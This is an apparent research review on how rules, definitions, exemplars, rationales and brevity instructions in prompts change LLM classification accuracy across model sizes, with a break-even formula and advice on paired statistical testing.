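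It can also be hard to tell whether a model is reasoning. *HyperThink* (2026) points out that even with thinking off, a model can reason step by step in its visible reply before answering. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) notes that one Gemini model still reasons a little at its lowest thinking setting, and that different companies' settings aren't fully comparable.

#### Hate speech and paraphrase

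These on/off comparisons cover only sentiment, so the nearest evidence on harmful content comes from ordinary models. *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (2025) found that asking for reasoning was mostly unhelpful and significantly improved results only on fake news. The models sometimes wrote explanations even when the prompt hadn't asked for any, which may be why asking for them helped so little.

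The abuse-detection survey reports a more positive result, that reasoning significantly improves performance on implicit hate. Part of its evidence is HateCOT, a collection of more than 52,000 abuse samples with written explanations. Training on these explanations helped models deal with new kinds of abuse, but asking for reasoning in a prompt may not have the same effect.

*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) found that 30 of 40 open reasoning models interpreted words like "some" and "or" more literally with thinking on. People usually take "some of the guests left" to mean that not all of them did, although the sentence is literally true if everyone left. A more literal reading could change whether a model labels two sentences as paraphrases. Whether its accuracy rises or falls would depend on which reading the annotators used.

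### Rationales as an aid to human reviewers

A rationale can be useful even if it doesn't improve accuracy, because it gives a moderator something to check that a label alone doesn't. For example, a moderator who reads that "those people" refers to a minority group can look at the conversation to see whether it does.

How much an explanation helps a reviewer depends on what the reviewer checks. Ye and Durrett examined InstructGPT's explanations for two flaws: stating something that the input contradicts, and failing to support the answer given. On the sentence pairs, 98.8% of the explanations supported the label, but only 62% of the labels were correct, so a reviewer who checked only whether the explanation supported the label would learn almost nothing about whether the label was right.

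Checking whether an explanation's facts were right was a much better way to judge the answer than checking whether the explanation supported it. On simple made-up questions, such as who in a list of people spends time with a student, the model answered first and then explained. The explanation's factual accuracy matched the answer's correctness in 89.6% of cases, while its support for the answer matched in only 57.2%. Ye and Durrett used automatic estimates of factual accuracy to decide how far to trust each answer, and this improved results on all three of their datasets.

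Rationales for hate speech labels contain fewer facts to check, because they often depend on what a phrase implies. The audit of ChatGPT's explanations also showed that a correct label can come with a wrong explanation. And the rationale may not describe how the model reached its label. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* reports that many written explanations seemed to justify an answer the model had already chosen.

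A platform that wants explanations for its moderators can first prompt for the label alone, then use a second prompt to request explanations for the posts that go to a human. This keeps the explanations from affecting the labels and avoids the loss that GPT-4.1 showed when a single prompt asked for both.

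## Why the effect can change sign as models improve

Rules lowered the average scores of the smaller Flan-T5 models and raised that of the largest. Adding a definition had nearly the opposite pattern across nine models, helping the least accurate model most and hurting the most accurate one. So the effect of adding text to a prompt can change sign in either direction as models improve. A change from helpful to harmful is easier to explain, because arithmetic alone can produce it even if every model responds to the added text in the same way.

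### The break-even point

Suppose a model labels a share *a* of texts correctly with the plain prompt. An addition to the prompt then corrects a share *r* of its errors (the rescue rate) and spoils a share *c* of its correct answers (the corruption rate). Errors make up 1 − *a* of the texts, so the addition gains (1 − *a*)*r* and loses *ac*:

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*r* − *ac*

If an addition to the prompt corrects 35% of a model's errors (*r* = 0.35) and spoils 10% of its correct answers (*c* = 0.10), its net effect depends on the model's starting accuracy. A model that starts at 60% makes 40 errors per 100 texts. The addition corrects 14 of them and spoils 6 of the 60 correct answers, for a net gain of 8 points. A model that starts at 90% makes only 10 errors, so the addition corrects 3.5 and spoils 9 of the 90 correct answers, for a net loss of 5.5 points. The better model loses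 accuracy because it has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil.

Setting the change to zero gives the break-even accuracy:

*a* = *r* / (*r* + *c*)

With these rates, the break-even point is 0.35 / 0.45, or about 78%. It depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If a model responds twice as strongly to the addition, so that both rates double, the break-even point stays the same, but the gains below it and the losses above it are larger.

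*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same formula for any step that revises a model's answers, and points out that the requirement rises quickly with accuracy. To break even, the rescue rate must be three times the corruption rate at 75% accuracy and 19 times at 95%. At 95% accuracy, a step that spoils more than about 5% of correct answers therefore lowers accuracy even if it corrects every error.

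The formula is exact for any one model, prompt and set of texts, but the rates can differ between models. In one of Reitich's experiments, a model solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again after reading another model's worked solutions. Llama 3.2 fell from 83.8% to 67.4% after reading Mistral's solutions, while Mistral rose from 34.6% to 85.2% after reading Llama's. With Llama's rescue and corruption rates, Mistral would have gained about 16 points because of its low starting accuracy. The other 34 points came from better rates, presumably because Llama's solutions were more often right.

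#### Do different models have similar rates?

The toxicity experiments by Casanova and colleagues provide a rough check. Averaged over their nine models, the right definition corrected about 33% of errors and made about 6% of correct answers wrong, so the break-even point is near 85% accuracy. The second column below shows the change each model would have had at those average rates.

| Plain accuracy | Predicted change with definition | Actual change with definition | Actual change with four exemplars |
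|---|---|---|---|
| 76.7% (Llama-3.1-8B) | +3.1 | +3.4 | −1.4 |
| 78.0% (Mistral-Small) | +2.6 | +3.0 | +2.8 |
| 79.8% (Llama-3.1-70B) | +1.9 | +2.3 | +1.4 |
| 80.5% (Mistral-7B) | +1.6 | +0.8 | +1.0 |
| 80.5% (Llama-3.3-70B) | +1.6 | +1.8 | +1.5 |
| 81.0% (Mixtral-8x7B) | +1.4 | +1.7 | +1.4 |
| 81.3% (DeepSeek-V3) | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.3 |
| 81.6% (GPT-4o-mini) | +1.2 | +1.7 | +2.5 |
| 83.3% (Qwen-2.5-72B) | +0.5 | −1.1 | +0.5 |

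The prediction is within half a point for seven of the nine models. The rates come from the same data, so the average had to match, but the decline from the top of the table to the bottom could have differed. Regression to the mean would produce a similar decline, so the match is only suggestive. Qwen lost accuracy even though it started below the break-even point, so its own rates must have been worse than average.

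In this experiment, starting accuracy predicts the effect of a definition reasonably well, but not the effect of exemplars. Exemplars hurt only the model with the lowest starting accuracy, and GPT-4o-mini, with the second-highest, gained nearly the most from them.

When a model is already very accurate, spoiling a very small share of its correct answers is enough to cancel the gain from correcting a sizeable share of its errors. When Paschalides and colleagues gave the commercial model Jev a definition on HateCheck, 1.4% of all labels changed from wrong to right and another 1.4% from right to wrong. If Jev's accuracy there was about 96%, close to its macro-F1, the definition corrected about a third of its errors but spoiled about 1.5% of its correct answers, which left accuracy unchanged. For CoPE, which also scores above 90 on HateCheck, the definition corrected 0.8% of labels and spoiled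 2.5%.

The rescue rate may also fall as models improve, since the remaining errors are likely to be hard ones. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), models tried to correct their own answers without outside help. The strongest, a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy, fixed 16.7% of its errors, compared with 26.8% for GPT-3.5 and 29.1% for a Claude model. At that rate, self-correction would raise the DeepSeek model's accuracy only if it spoiled fewer than about 1.1% of its correct answers. The experiment did not involve classification prompts, and the DeepSeek model made few errors from which to estimate a rate.

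### Four possible explanations

The simplest explanation for a change of sign is that a good model has little room left to improve. This can shrink the gain from adding rules, examples or rationales to zero, but a loss also requires the addition to cause errors on some items the model would otherwise classify correctly. If lack of room is the main cause, the effect should depend on how well a model already does on the task, whatever its size, and the addition should help every model on a task where they all do badly.

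Another possibility is that a model needs a minimum level of ability to use a long list of rules. Models above that level can find the relevant rule and apply it, but for weaker models the list is clutter that separates the question from the text. If so, the effect should change in the opposite direction, from harm to help, as models improve. Removing the one rule that matters for a case should also affect only the more capable models, as it did on the sentiment suite.

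A third explanation is that capable models have strong priors about what a task means. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) gave a mathematical version of this idea in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Documents tend to stick to one topic and style, so a model that is learning to predict text has to learn to infer these hidden features from what it has read so far. When the prompt contains examples, the model infers the task they share in the same way. Its belief in each possible task is proportional to how plausible that task was beforehand, multiplied by how well the task accounts for the prompt:

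P(task | prompt) ∝ P(task) × P(prompt | task)

Guidance in a prompt may be too weak to overcome a model's strong prior, and it is redundant if it agrees with that prior. Suppose a model starts with odds of 9 to 1 that "hate speech" has its ordinary meaning rather than a platform's unusual one. If the prompt supports the unusual meaning by 3 to 1, the ordinary meaning is still ahead by 3 to 1. If the prompt supports the ordinary meaning by 3 to 1 instead, the odds rise to 27 to 1. The probability of the ordinary meaning then rises only from 90% to about 96%, so few labels change.

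Xie and colleagues proved their result for an idealised kind of training text and tested it on small models trained on artificial data. They found cases where a model did better with no examples than with a few. Their theory is about examples, so applying it to written rules is an extrapolation. It also doesn't explain very well why guidance would lower accuracy, since an ideal reasoner would ignore redundant advice. Accuracy falls only if the guidance moves the model's answers away from the dataset's labels, either because it conflicts with how the annotators worked or because the model misreads it.

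Casanova and colleagues found some signs of strong priors. The correlation between a model's own description of toxicity and its accuracy was even higher with four examples in the prompt (0.62) than with the plain prompt. Among the six models in their main statistical analysis, Llama-3.1-70B had the lowest rescue rate but benefited most from getting the right definition instead of a wrong one. The researchers suggest that larger models have priors that are harder to override but make better use of suitable guidance.

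The last explanation is that models can apply rules too literally. People write rules loosely and expect readers to notice when one doesn't apply. A model that follows instructions closely but misses the writer's intention may apply a rule to every text that fits the wording. If so, a badly worded rule should cause more errors in models that follow instructions more closely, and it should be possible to trace the new errors to that rule and fix them by rewording it.

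These explanations can all be true at once because they concern different parts of the formula. A model with little room to improve has a high *a*. The ability to use rules raises *r*, a strong prior lowers both *r* and *c*, and following rules literally raises *c*.

### Testing the explanations on Flan-T5, Zephyr and ChatGPT

The rule experiment by Luz de Araujo and Roth covers enough models and tasks for a loose test of these predictions. The break-even formula doesn't apply directly to their score G, which is a harmonic mean, and they published totals rather than the number of answers each prompt corrected or spoiled.

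#### Sentiment

Without exemplars, the effect of rules on sentiment classification depends much more closely on a model's starting score than on its size. Of the four models that start at or below 82.1, the smallest doesn't change and the other three gain up to 3.8 points. The three models that start at 89.2 or above all score lower with rules.

In order of starting score, the changes are 0.0, +1.3, +3.8, +2.0, −2.1, −0.9 and −3.7. The effect rises and then falls, as one would expect if models first become able to use rules and later have few errors left for the rules to correct. But seven models from three families are too few to establish this pattern.

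The pattern mostly disappears when the prompts with and without rules both contain exemplars. Zephyr then scores 83.0 without rules, lower than it did without exemplars, and adding rules lowers its score by 4.8 points. The 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scores 86.9 without rules and about the same with them. Zephyr had more room to improve but did much worse, so something other than its starting score must have raised its corruption rate or lowered its rescue rate.

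A lack of room to improve also can't account for the size of ChatGPT's losses. Applying the rules too literally may explain some of its errors, such as labelling a film review neutral, but many were cruder. For example, it cited a rule about contractions for questions that contain none.

#### Paraphrase

Starting scores don't reliably predict the effect on paraphrase. Zephyr starts lowest, at 63.3, and still loses 2 points. The smallest Flan-T5 starts at 71.1 and loses 3.4, while ChatGPT starts at 74.8 and gains slightly. A minimum level of ability could explain the results within the Flan-T5 family only if that level is above 11 billion parameters for a list of 53 rules. That is possible, since ChatGPT is also the only model whose paraphrase score fell clearly when the matching rule was missing.

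A more specific explanation is that the models already had strong priors about the task. Many of the paraphrase rules repeat what a capable model has already learned, and the Flan-T5 models were probably trained on these Quora questions without such rules. This would explain why even the larger versions' performance dropped so much, but the experiment didn't test the explanation on an unfamiliar paraphrase dataset.

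#### Hate speech

Lack of room to improve does not explain why rules fail to help some models on the hate-speech data, since every model starts with a score below 40. Rules do not help the smallest Flan-T5, and they lower the score of the 250-million-parameter version on both datasets. The models with the highest starting scores tend to gain the most. On Founta, the three that start above 33 gain between 4.6 and 11.1 points, and the other four gain at most 2.7.

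The results fit much better with the idea that a model needs a minimum level of ability to benefit, since the gains within the Flan-T5 family grow with size. This idea doesn't explain why ChatGPT gained less than Zephyr, but that result doesn't contradict it, because it implies nothing about how gains differ among models above the minimum.

The content of the rules probably matters too, because some of the hate-speech rules supply conventions, such as how to label a reclaimed slur. Rules of this kind can override a model's prior, but only if the model can apply them. The sentiment suite has a similar convention, that sexual orientation is irrelevant to sentiment. ChatGPT labelled a sentence calling someone "an asexual prostitute" negative without the fairness rules, but "neutral", as the suite expects, when the prompt included them. Across all models and prompts, the fairness rules raised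 the pass rate on such cases by 7.6 points.

Newer models with 2 to 4 billion parameters gained from the much longer rules that Gupta and colleagues gave them, so the ability a model needs to benefit from rules does not correspond to a fixed number of parameters.

### A constrained prompt on GPT-4o and GPT-5

Khan (2025) makes the best-known claim that detailed prompts begin to hurt as models improve, and calls the effect "the Prompting Inversion". *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* tests three OpenAI models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with three prompts. The first contained only the problem, and the second added "Let's think step-by-step". The third, which Khan calls Sculpting, told the model to act as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine", use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, avoid outside common sense and show every step.

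| Accuracy | Problem only | Step by step | Constrained prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 100 problems | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o, 100 problems | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5, 100 problems | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5, 1,317 problems | 94.0% | 96.4% | 94.0% |

Khan argues that the constraints prevented errors in GPT-4o but caused them in GPT-5. In one problem, Ben's phone is "two times older" than a phone that is one year old. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-5 correctly took this to mean twice as old. With the constrained prompt, it added two years to one and answered three. In another problem, GPT-5 with the constrained prompt refused to calculate the income from lemonade sold "at the same price" on two days, because the phrase might refer to the total and not the price per cup. Both are examples of over-literal application, since the instruction to avoid common sense stopped the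 model from reading the words in their ordinary sense.

The results support a smaller claim, that the constraints stopped helping with GPT-5 but did no net harm. On the full benchmark, GPT-5 made 79 errors with the constrained prompt and 79 with the problem alone. The constraints look harmful only in comparison with the step-by-step prompt, which produced 31 fewer errors, a reasonably solid difference. GPT-4o solved only four more problems out of 100 with the constrained prompt than with the step-by-step one, which could easily be chance.

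The break-even formula can account for much of this without assuming that constraints hold back the stronger model. GPT-4o started at 88% and had 12 errors to correct, while GPT-5 started at 97% on the same problems and had three. On the full benchmark, the constrained prompt must have corrected exactly as many of GPT-5's answers as it made wrong. As a rule of thumb, Khan recommends constraints when a model scores below 90% on a validation set and a simple prompt when it scores above 95%. This rule in effect estimates a break-even point, but only for one prompt and one kind of problem.

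Some details of Khan's study are also doubtful. Khan ran each prompt once and gives the GPT-5 model an identifier dated October 2024, well before OpenAI released GPT-5. In one case study, Khan asks for the next term after 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 and counts 17 as a common-sense error. Khan gives 18 as the correct answer, but 17 is the number that continues the printed sequence.

GSM8K is not a classification task, and step-by-step working helps more with its problems than with labelling a film review. OpenAI has not disclosed how many parameters GPT-4o or GPT-5 has, and GPT-5 also had newer training and built-in reasoning. Even a clear reversal between them would show only that something about the newer model changed the effect, and that may not be its size.

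### Brevity and inverse scaling

"Inverse scaling" means that larger models do worse than smaller ones on a task. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find such tasks, documented 11, many of them built around distractors or misleading patterns. Inverse scaling concerns the score, whereas the question here is how much an addition to the prompt changes the score. The two are related because a prompt that suits small models better than large ones can make the large models look worse than they are.

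In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 models, from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and reading. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than the largest ones. Hakim suspected that the large models made mistakes because they answered at too much length, so he asked three small and four larger models to answer those problems briefly, in under 50 words for mathematics and under 10 for reading.

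With an instruction to be brief, the larger models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell from 84.4% to 81.3%. The gap shrank from 44.2 points to 14.8, and the larger models overtook the small ones on the mathematics and science problems from two of the benchmarks. If wordiness was the cause, the same instruction had opposite effects on large and small models.

The choice of problems makes these figures hard to trust. The 115 problems qualified because large models had done badly on them and small ones well, so part of the gap between the two groups was probably luck. Changing the prompt gives each model a fresh attempt, which removes some of that luck. This would raise the large models' scores and lower the small models' slightly, as happened here, even if brevity had no effect. It could also explain why the larger models moved ahead on two benchmarks, since they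 do better on most problems. Hakim did not test brevity on the other 1,370 problems, where it might have lowered the large models' accuracy.

He also chose some of the larger models because they tended to be wordy, and he calls the reduction in the gap an upper estimate. Two of the four have 32 and 67 billion parameters, below the 70 billion he used to define a large model in the main analysis.

BoolQ, the benchmark closest to classification, asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. It was the only one of the five benchmarks on which brevity didn't narrow the gap, which grew from 23.5 points to 24.3. Hakim suggests that a model needs some elaboration to combine information from different sentences. A typical classification prompt already asks for a single label, so the answer has little wordiness to remove unless the prompt also asks for a rationale.

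## How to measure whether a prompt addition helps

Some of the reversals reported for larger models may come from how researchers chose the problems, worded the prompts or scored the answers. An experiment on prompt additions has to separate the effect of the addition from the effects of these choices, and then test whether the addition's effect differs between models.

### Which prompts to run

To separate the effects of rules, examples and a rationale request, a researcher has to test every combination of the three, which takes eight prompts (2 × 2 × 2). Luz de Araujo and Roth tested six of the eight, leaving out the two that request a rationale without giving rules.

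Testing every combination of additions also shows how much their effects overlap. For the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 on the Founta tweets, rules added 11.1 points to the plain prompt but only 6.8 to a prompt that already had examples.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) applied this approach on a larger scale, with 64 prompts built from six parts: a role, a definition of the topic, classification rules, the wording of the labels, a description of the data and a cue to reason. Across papers and models, classification rules were associated with the largest rise in agreement with human labels (about 0.031), followed by label wording (0.016) and the role (0.013). These figures are averages over the different combinations of the other parts, so they don't show whether rules help more in a short prompt than in a long one.

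Another useful prompt replaces the rules with irrelevant text of the same length, to separate the effect of length from the effect of content. To study the effect of model size, the researcher should run all the prompts on at least three or four sizes from one model family, because two sizes are too few to show a trend.

### Wording and format

The layout of a prompt can matter as much as its content. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tried ten layouts on each of 53 tasks. The layouts differed only in details that carry no meaning, such as the punctuation after a field name, the spacing between fields and capitalization. The median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 accuracy points, larger than many of the effects of rules and definitions. The largest gap was 76 points, for the 13-billion-parameter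 Llama 2.

Layout can also reverse a comparison between model sizes. When one of two Llama 2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, beat the other by at least two points, a different layout gave the other model a lead of at least two points about 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 texts. Testing on more texts doesn't solve this, since each result can be accurate for the layout used.

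In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested about 5,000 paraphrased instructions and found that wording made a significant difference on 21 of 25 tasks. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of the 780-million-parameter Flan-T5 by an average of 28% and raised that of the 3-billion-parameter version by 46%. In the experiment by Luz de Araujo and Roth, the average effect of handwritten rules changes from negative to positive between these two sizes. They tested only one handwritten version of each rule, so it is hard to know whether another version would have changed the size at which the effect becomes positive, as ChatGPT's rules did.

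Newer models are still sensitive to prompt wording. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) tested two models on sorting the TREC questions by type, using 20 prompts with the same meaning. Accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 39.2% to 75.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. The best prompt for GPT-4o-mini told it to "examine the meaning of the question", while the worst asked what kind of answer someone would expect.

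Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, changed only the character that separates one example from the next. Across 30 characters, the scores of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters varied by 18 to 29 points on the exam-style test MMLU. On a common-sense test, scores varied by 40 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and by 29 for the 8-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o scored 33.0 on MMLU with a question mark as the separator and 78.6 with "@". Its average across separators was 69.3, so an experimenter who happened to use the question mark would have badly underestimated the model.

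Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, concluded instead that larger models and prompts with examples are less sensitive. They tested 50 open models and measured sensitivity by how much a small change in the template altered the influence of particular word combinations on the model's output score. Most of the important influences changed even when the answer stayed the same. A larger model could therefore be less sensitive on this measure and still vary as much in accuracy as a smaller one.

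Some of the reported sensitivity to prompt templates comes from the scoring method. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested models with 12 templates, mostly on question answering. When they scored Gemma 2 on science questions by the probability it gave each option, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. When another language model judged its written answers, the standard deviation was half a point. Individual answers can still change when average accuracy is stable. When people checked a sample of answers from all six of the study's datasets, at least one template changed the answer from right to wrong or the reverse on 27% of the questions.

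#### How many wordings

Swapping in a few synonyms isn't enough to test whether a result depends on wording. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), synonyms changed the results by about 3 percentage points, which could have been chance, while restructuring the clauses produced results that differed from those of other phrasings by 8 to 28 points. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) used at least five wordings for each task, and a person checked that each machine-written paraphrase suited the task.

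Researchers should test each prompt wording with and without the addition and calculate a separate gain for each wording. Suppose the gains from adding rules are +4, +1, −2, +5 and +2 points with five wordings. The average gain is 2 points, but with so few wordings the 95% margin of error is about 3.4 points, so the rules may not help on average. Testing ten times as many texts would measure each of the five gains more precisely but would leave this margin almost unchanged. Researchers should likewise test worked examples in several random selections and orders.

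It also helps to run the plain prompt twice. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) found that outputs can vary even at a temperature of zero, which makes the model pick its most probable next token, and that the amount of variation depends on the model and the prompt. Dwivedi and Soni, who varied the number of exemplars from none to eight, assumed that this setting guarantees identical outputs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a "null test", which compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. If such a test shows a two-point difference, a two-point gain from adding rules is weak evidence that the rules help.

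### How many texts

With 200 texts and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2.1 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 4.2 points, so the model's true accuracy is plausibly between 86% and 94%.

That margin is the wrong one for comparing two prompts on the same texts, because most texts get the same label from both and tell the researcher nothing about the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each question instead of comparing two averages. If *p* is the share of all texts that an addition corrects and *q* the share it spoils, the change in accuracy is *p* − *q*, and for *n* texts its margin is

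1.96 × √((*p* + *q* − (*p* − *q*)²) / *n*)

When Paschalides and colleagues gave the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model a definition of hate speech, 7% of its labels on the Dynamic texts changed from wrong to right and 14% from right to wrong, so accuracy fell by 7 percentage points. The table shows the margin of error with all 4,120 texts and what it would have been with only 200. The unpaired row assumes that accuracy fell from 75% to 68%.

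| Margin around a loss of 7 points | 200 texts | 4,120 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 8.8 | 1.9 |
| Paired | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Paired, adjusted for 28 comparisons | 10.0 | 2.2 |

With 200 texts, a paired analysis would barely detect the loss, and an unpaired one would miss it. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of models and found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items as a paired test. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the noise further. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), controlled experiments can then detect differences several times smaller.

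The usual paired test for accuracy is McNemar's, which uses only the texts whose labels changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In the 200-text example, adding the definition corrects 14 labels and makes 28 correct ones wrong. If the definition had no real effect, each of the 42 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time.

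Detecting a small effect takes far more texts. If an addition corrects the model's label on 6% of texts and makes a correct label wrong on 4%, a researcher needs about 2,000 texts for an 80% chance of detecting the 2-point gain. The 872 reviews in the SST-2 validation set would give a margin of error of 2.1 points, which is larger than the gain.

#### The paired bootstrap

A paired bootstrap can give a confidence interval for the difference in macro-F1. The formula above can't, because macro-F1 is not an average over texts. The researcher draws texts at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, keeping both prompts' labels for each text together. The researcher then calculates each prompt's macro-F1 on the new set and records the difference. After 10,000 repetitions, the interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of the differences.

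Drawing texts one at a time can make the interval too narrow if some are near copies. HateCheck puts the names of different groups into the same sentence templates, and many Dynamic texts are edited versions of others. If every HateCheck sentence came in seven versions and a model always treated all seven alike, the 3,728 cases would carry only as much information as about 530, and the true margin would be about 2.6 times the calculated one. Paschalides and colleagues dealt with this by drawing whole groups of linked texts. Mamaev and colleagues, who compared competing definitions, did something similar with news reports that shared a week, a place and a keyword.

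*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Messing that found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

#### Many comparisons

Testing seven models on four datasets gives 28 comparisons. If a definition had no effect on any of them, about one test in 20 would still look significant at the usual 5% level, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 76%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which makes each interval about 60% wider. With this correction, the 7-point loss remains clear with 4,120 texts but not with 200.

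Holm's method controls the same risk and detects more real effects. It tests the smallest p-value against 5% divided by 28, the next against 5% divided by 27, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) combines it with exact McNemar tests and also reports how many answers each method changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

### Comparing the effect between model sizes

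The claim that rules help small models but not large ones is about the difference between two effects. A significant gain in the small model and a nonsignificant one in the large model don't show that the effects differ, though researchers often cite such results as support.

Suppose rules raise a small model's accuracy by 3 points and lower a large model's by 1, each with a margin of error of 2 points. The large model's loss could be due to chance, but the two effects differ by 4 points. If the two estimates are independent, the margin of error for that difference is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points, so the effects do seem to differ. If the large model had instead gained 1 point, the difference would be only 2 points, which is within the 2.8-point margin. Only the small model's gain would be significant, but there would be no good evidence that size matters.

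If both models label the same texts, their estimates aren't independent. To allow for this, the researcher can draw one set of texts for both models in each round of the bootstrap and record the difference between their gains. With models of several sizes, the researcher can also test whether the gain rises or falls steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. That test has only as many data points as there are models, however many texts each one labels.

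A result that isn't significant doesn't show that an addition has no effect. A measured gain of 0.5 points with a margin of error of 6 points is compatible with anything from a 5.5-point loss to a 6.5-point gain. To support a claim of no effect, the researcher can decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, then test whether the true difference is that small. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) did this when comparing a plain prompt with more elaborate ones for eight models on the American law school admission test, with a range of 2 points either way.

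### Faults in the scoring

A parser can fail on more of the answers to one prompt than to another, and the failures then look like an effect of the prompt. In the experiment by Dwivedi and Soni, the original parser found no label in 19.5% of Llama 3.3 70B's answers when the prompt had no exemplars and in 76% when it had five. Macro-F1 seemed to fall by 54 points, from 79.6 to 25.6. With a corrected parser, it fell by about 12 points, from 90.7 to 78.5.

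Dwivedi and Soni say that the fault deflated scores by "up to 206%". They mean that the corrected score of 78.5 is 206% higher than the original, since a score can't fall by more than 100%.

Their explanation of the fault is also doubtful. They say the original parser missed labels inside longer sentences, such as "World" at the end of an answer classifying an article. But the code they published searches the whole answer for each label, ignoring capitalization, and would have found this label. Without the raw outputs, a reader can't tell what went wrong.

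The corrected parser could still mislabel answers, since it takes the first label it finds. An answer such as "This is not about sports but business" would count as "Sports". A low failure rate therefore doesn't prove that a parser works. Someone should compare a sample of its labels with the model's answers for every prompt.

Dwivedi and Soni also report an implausible effect size, a Cohen's *d* of 10.98 for Llama 3.1 8B's gain from two exemplars. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual results. Each label is either right or wrong, so if accuracy was close to the macro-F1 scores of 52.5 and 86.6, the spread was about 0.43 and *d* should be about 0.8. The researchers attribute the figure to very consistent failures without exemplars, but a model that is right about half the time has nearly the largest possible spread. A *d* of 10.98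 requires a spread of about 0.03, which is close to the standard error of the overall scores in their results. They probably divided by the standard error instead of the spread, which makes *d* grow with the size of the test set even when the effect stays the same.

#### Missing labels

An output limit can also create a false effect. If a prompt leads to longer answers, the limit cuts off more of them before the label, as happened with some of ChatGPT's rationales. The researcher should raise the limit until almost no answers hit it.

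If some answers still have no label, the result can depend on how the researcher treats them. Suppose prompt A gets 170 of 200 texts right, or 85%. Prompt B produces 150 labels, of which 135 are right. Prompt B's accuracy is 67.5% if missing labels count as errors and 90% if the researcher leaves them out. Leaving them out also compares the prompts on different texts, and the texts that lead a model to write at length may be the hard ones. It is safer to count missing labels as errors in the main result and report the other figure beside it.

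A mismatch between the labels in a prompt and those in a dataset has a similar effect. With the film reviews, for example, the prompt allowed "neutral" as an answer, but it was never correct. Counting how often each prompt produces a label that isn't in the dataset would show how much of a loss comes from this mismatch.

### Misleading baselines

A model may have seen the test texts or the plain instruction in training, and either can inflate its baseline score. Flan-T5, for example, had probably seen the Quora questions. Mizrahi and colleagues cite earlier work that found models do better with instructions from their training than with new paraphrases. Testing on new texts with newly written instructions avoids both problems.

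A very high baseline also makes improvement hard to measure. At 97% accuracy, a model makes about six errors on 200 texts, which is too few to show whether an addition corrects a third of them or none. The researcher needs harder texts or many more texts.

#### Regression to the mean

Chance alone can make weaker models appear to benefit more when a researcher plots each model's gain against its baseline score. Suppose ten models all have a true accuracy of 80%, and a researcher tests each one twice with the same prompt, using a new random set of 200 texts each time. A model that happens to score 84% on the first test will score about 80% on the second, an apparent loss of 4 points, while one that first scores 76% will appear to gain about 4. The expected correlation between the first score and the change is about −0.7.

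Testing both prompts on the same texts removes much of the luck that comes from the choice of texts, but a model can also have a low baseline because the wording of the plain prompt suits it badly. Such wording might explain why the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 35.8 points from splitting the question, a gain too large to be explained by an unlucky sample of 3,203 MHS comments.

A simple solution is to measure each model's baseline on half of the texts and half of the wordings, and its gain on the other halves. Luck in the baseline then no longer affects the gain. A researcher who tries several rules and keeps the best should also measure its benefit on texts that were not used to choose it.

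### Accuracy and adherence need separate tests

All these methods measure agreement with human labels, which can't show whether a model followed the definition in the prompt.

In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li propose an audit to find the source of each common type of error. They run the model on a development set, find the labels it most often confuses, and read five to ten texts for each confusion. If the written rule clearly supports the human label, the model made the mistake. If the rule supports the model's label, or similar texts have different human labels, the problem is in the reference labels. If the rule is incomplete or contradicts another rule, the codebook needs rewriting. If only a new decision about what the concept covers can settle the case, the researchers leave the rule alone.

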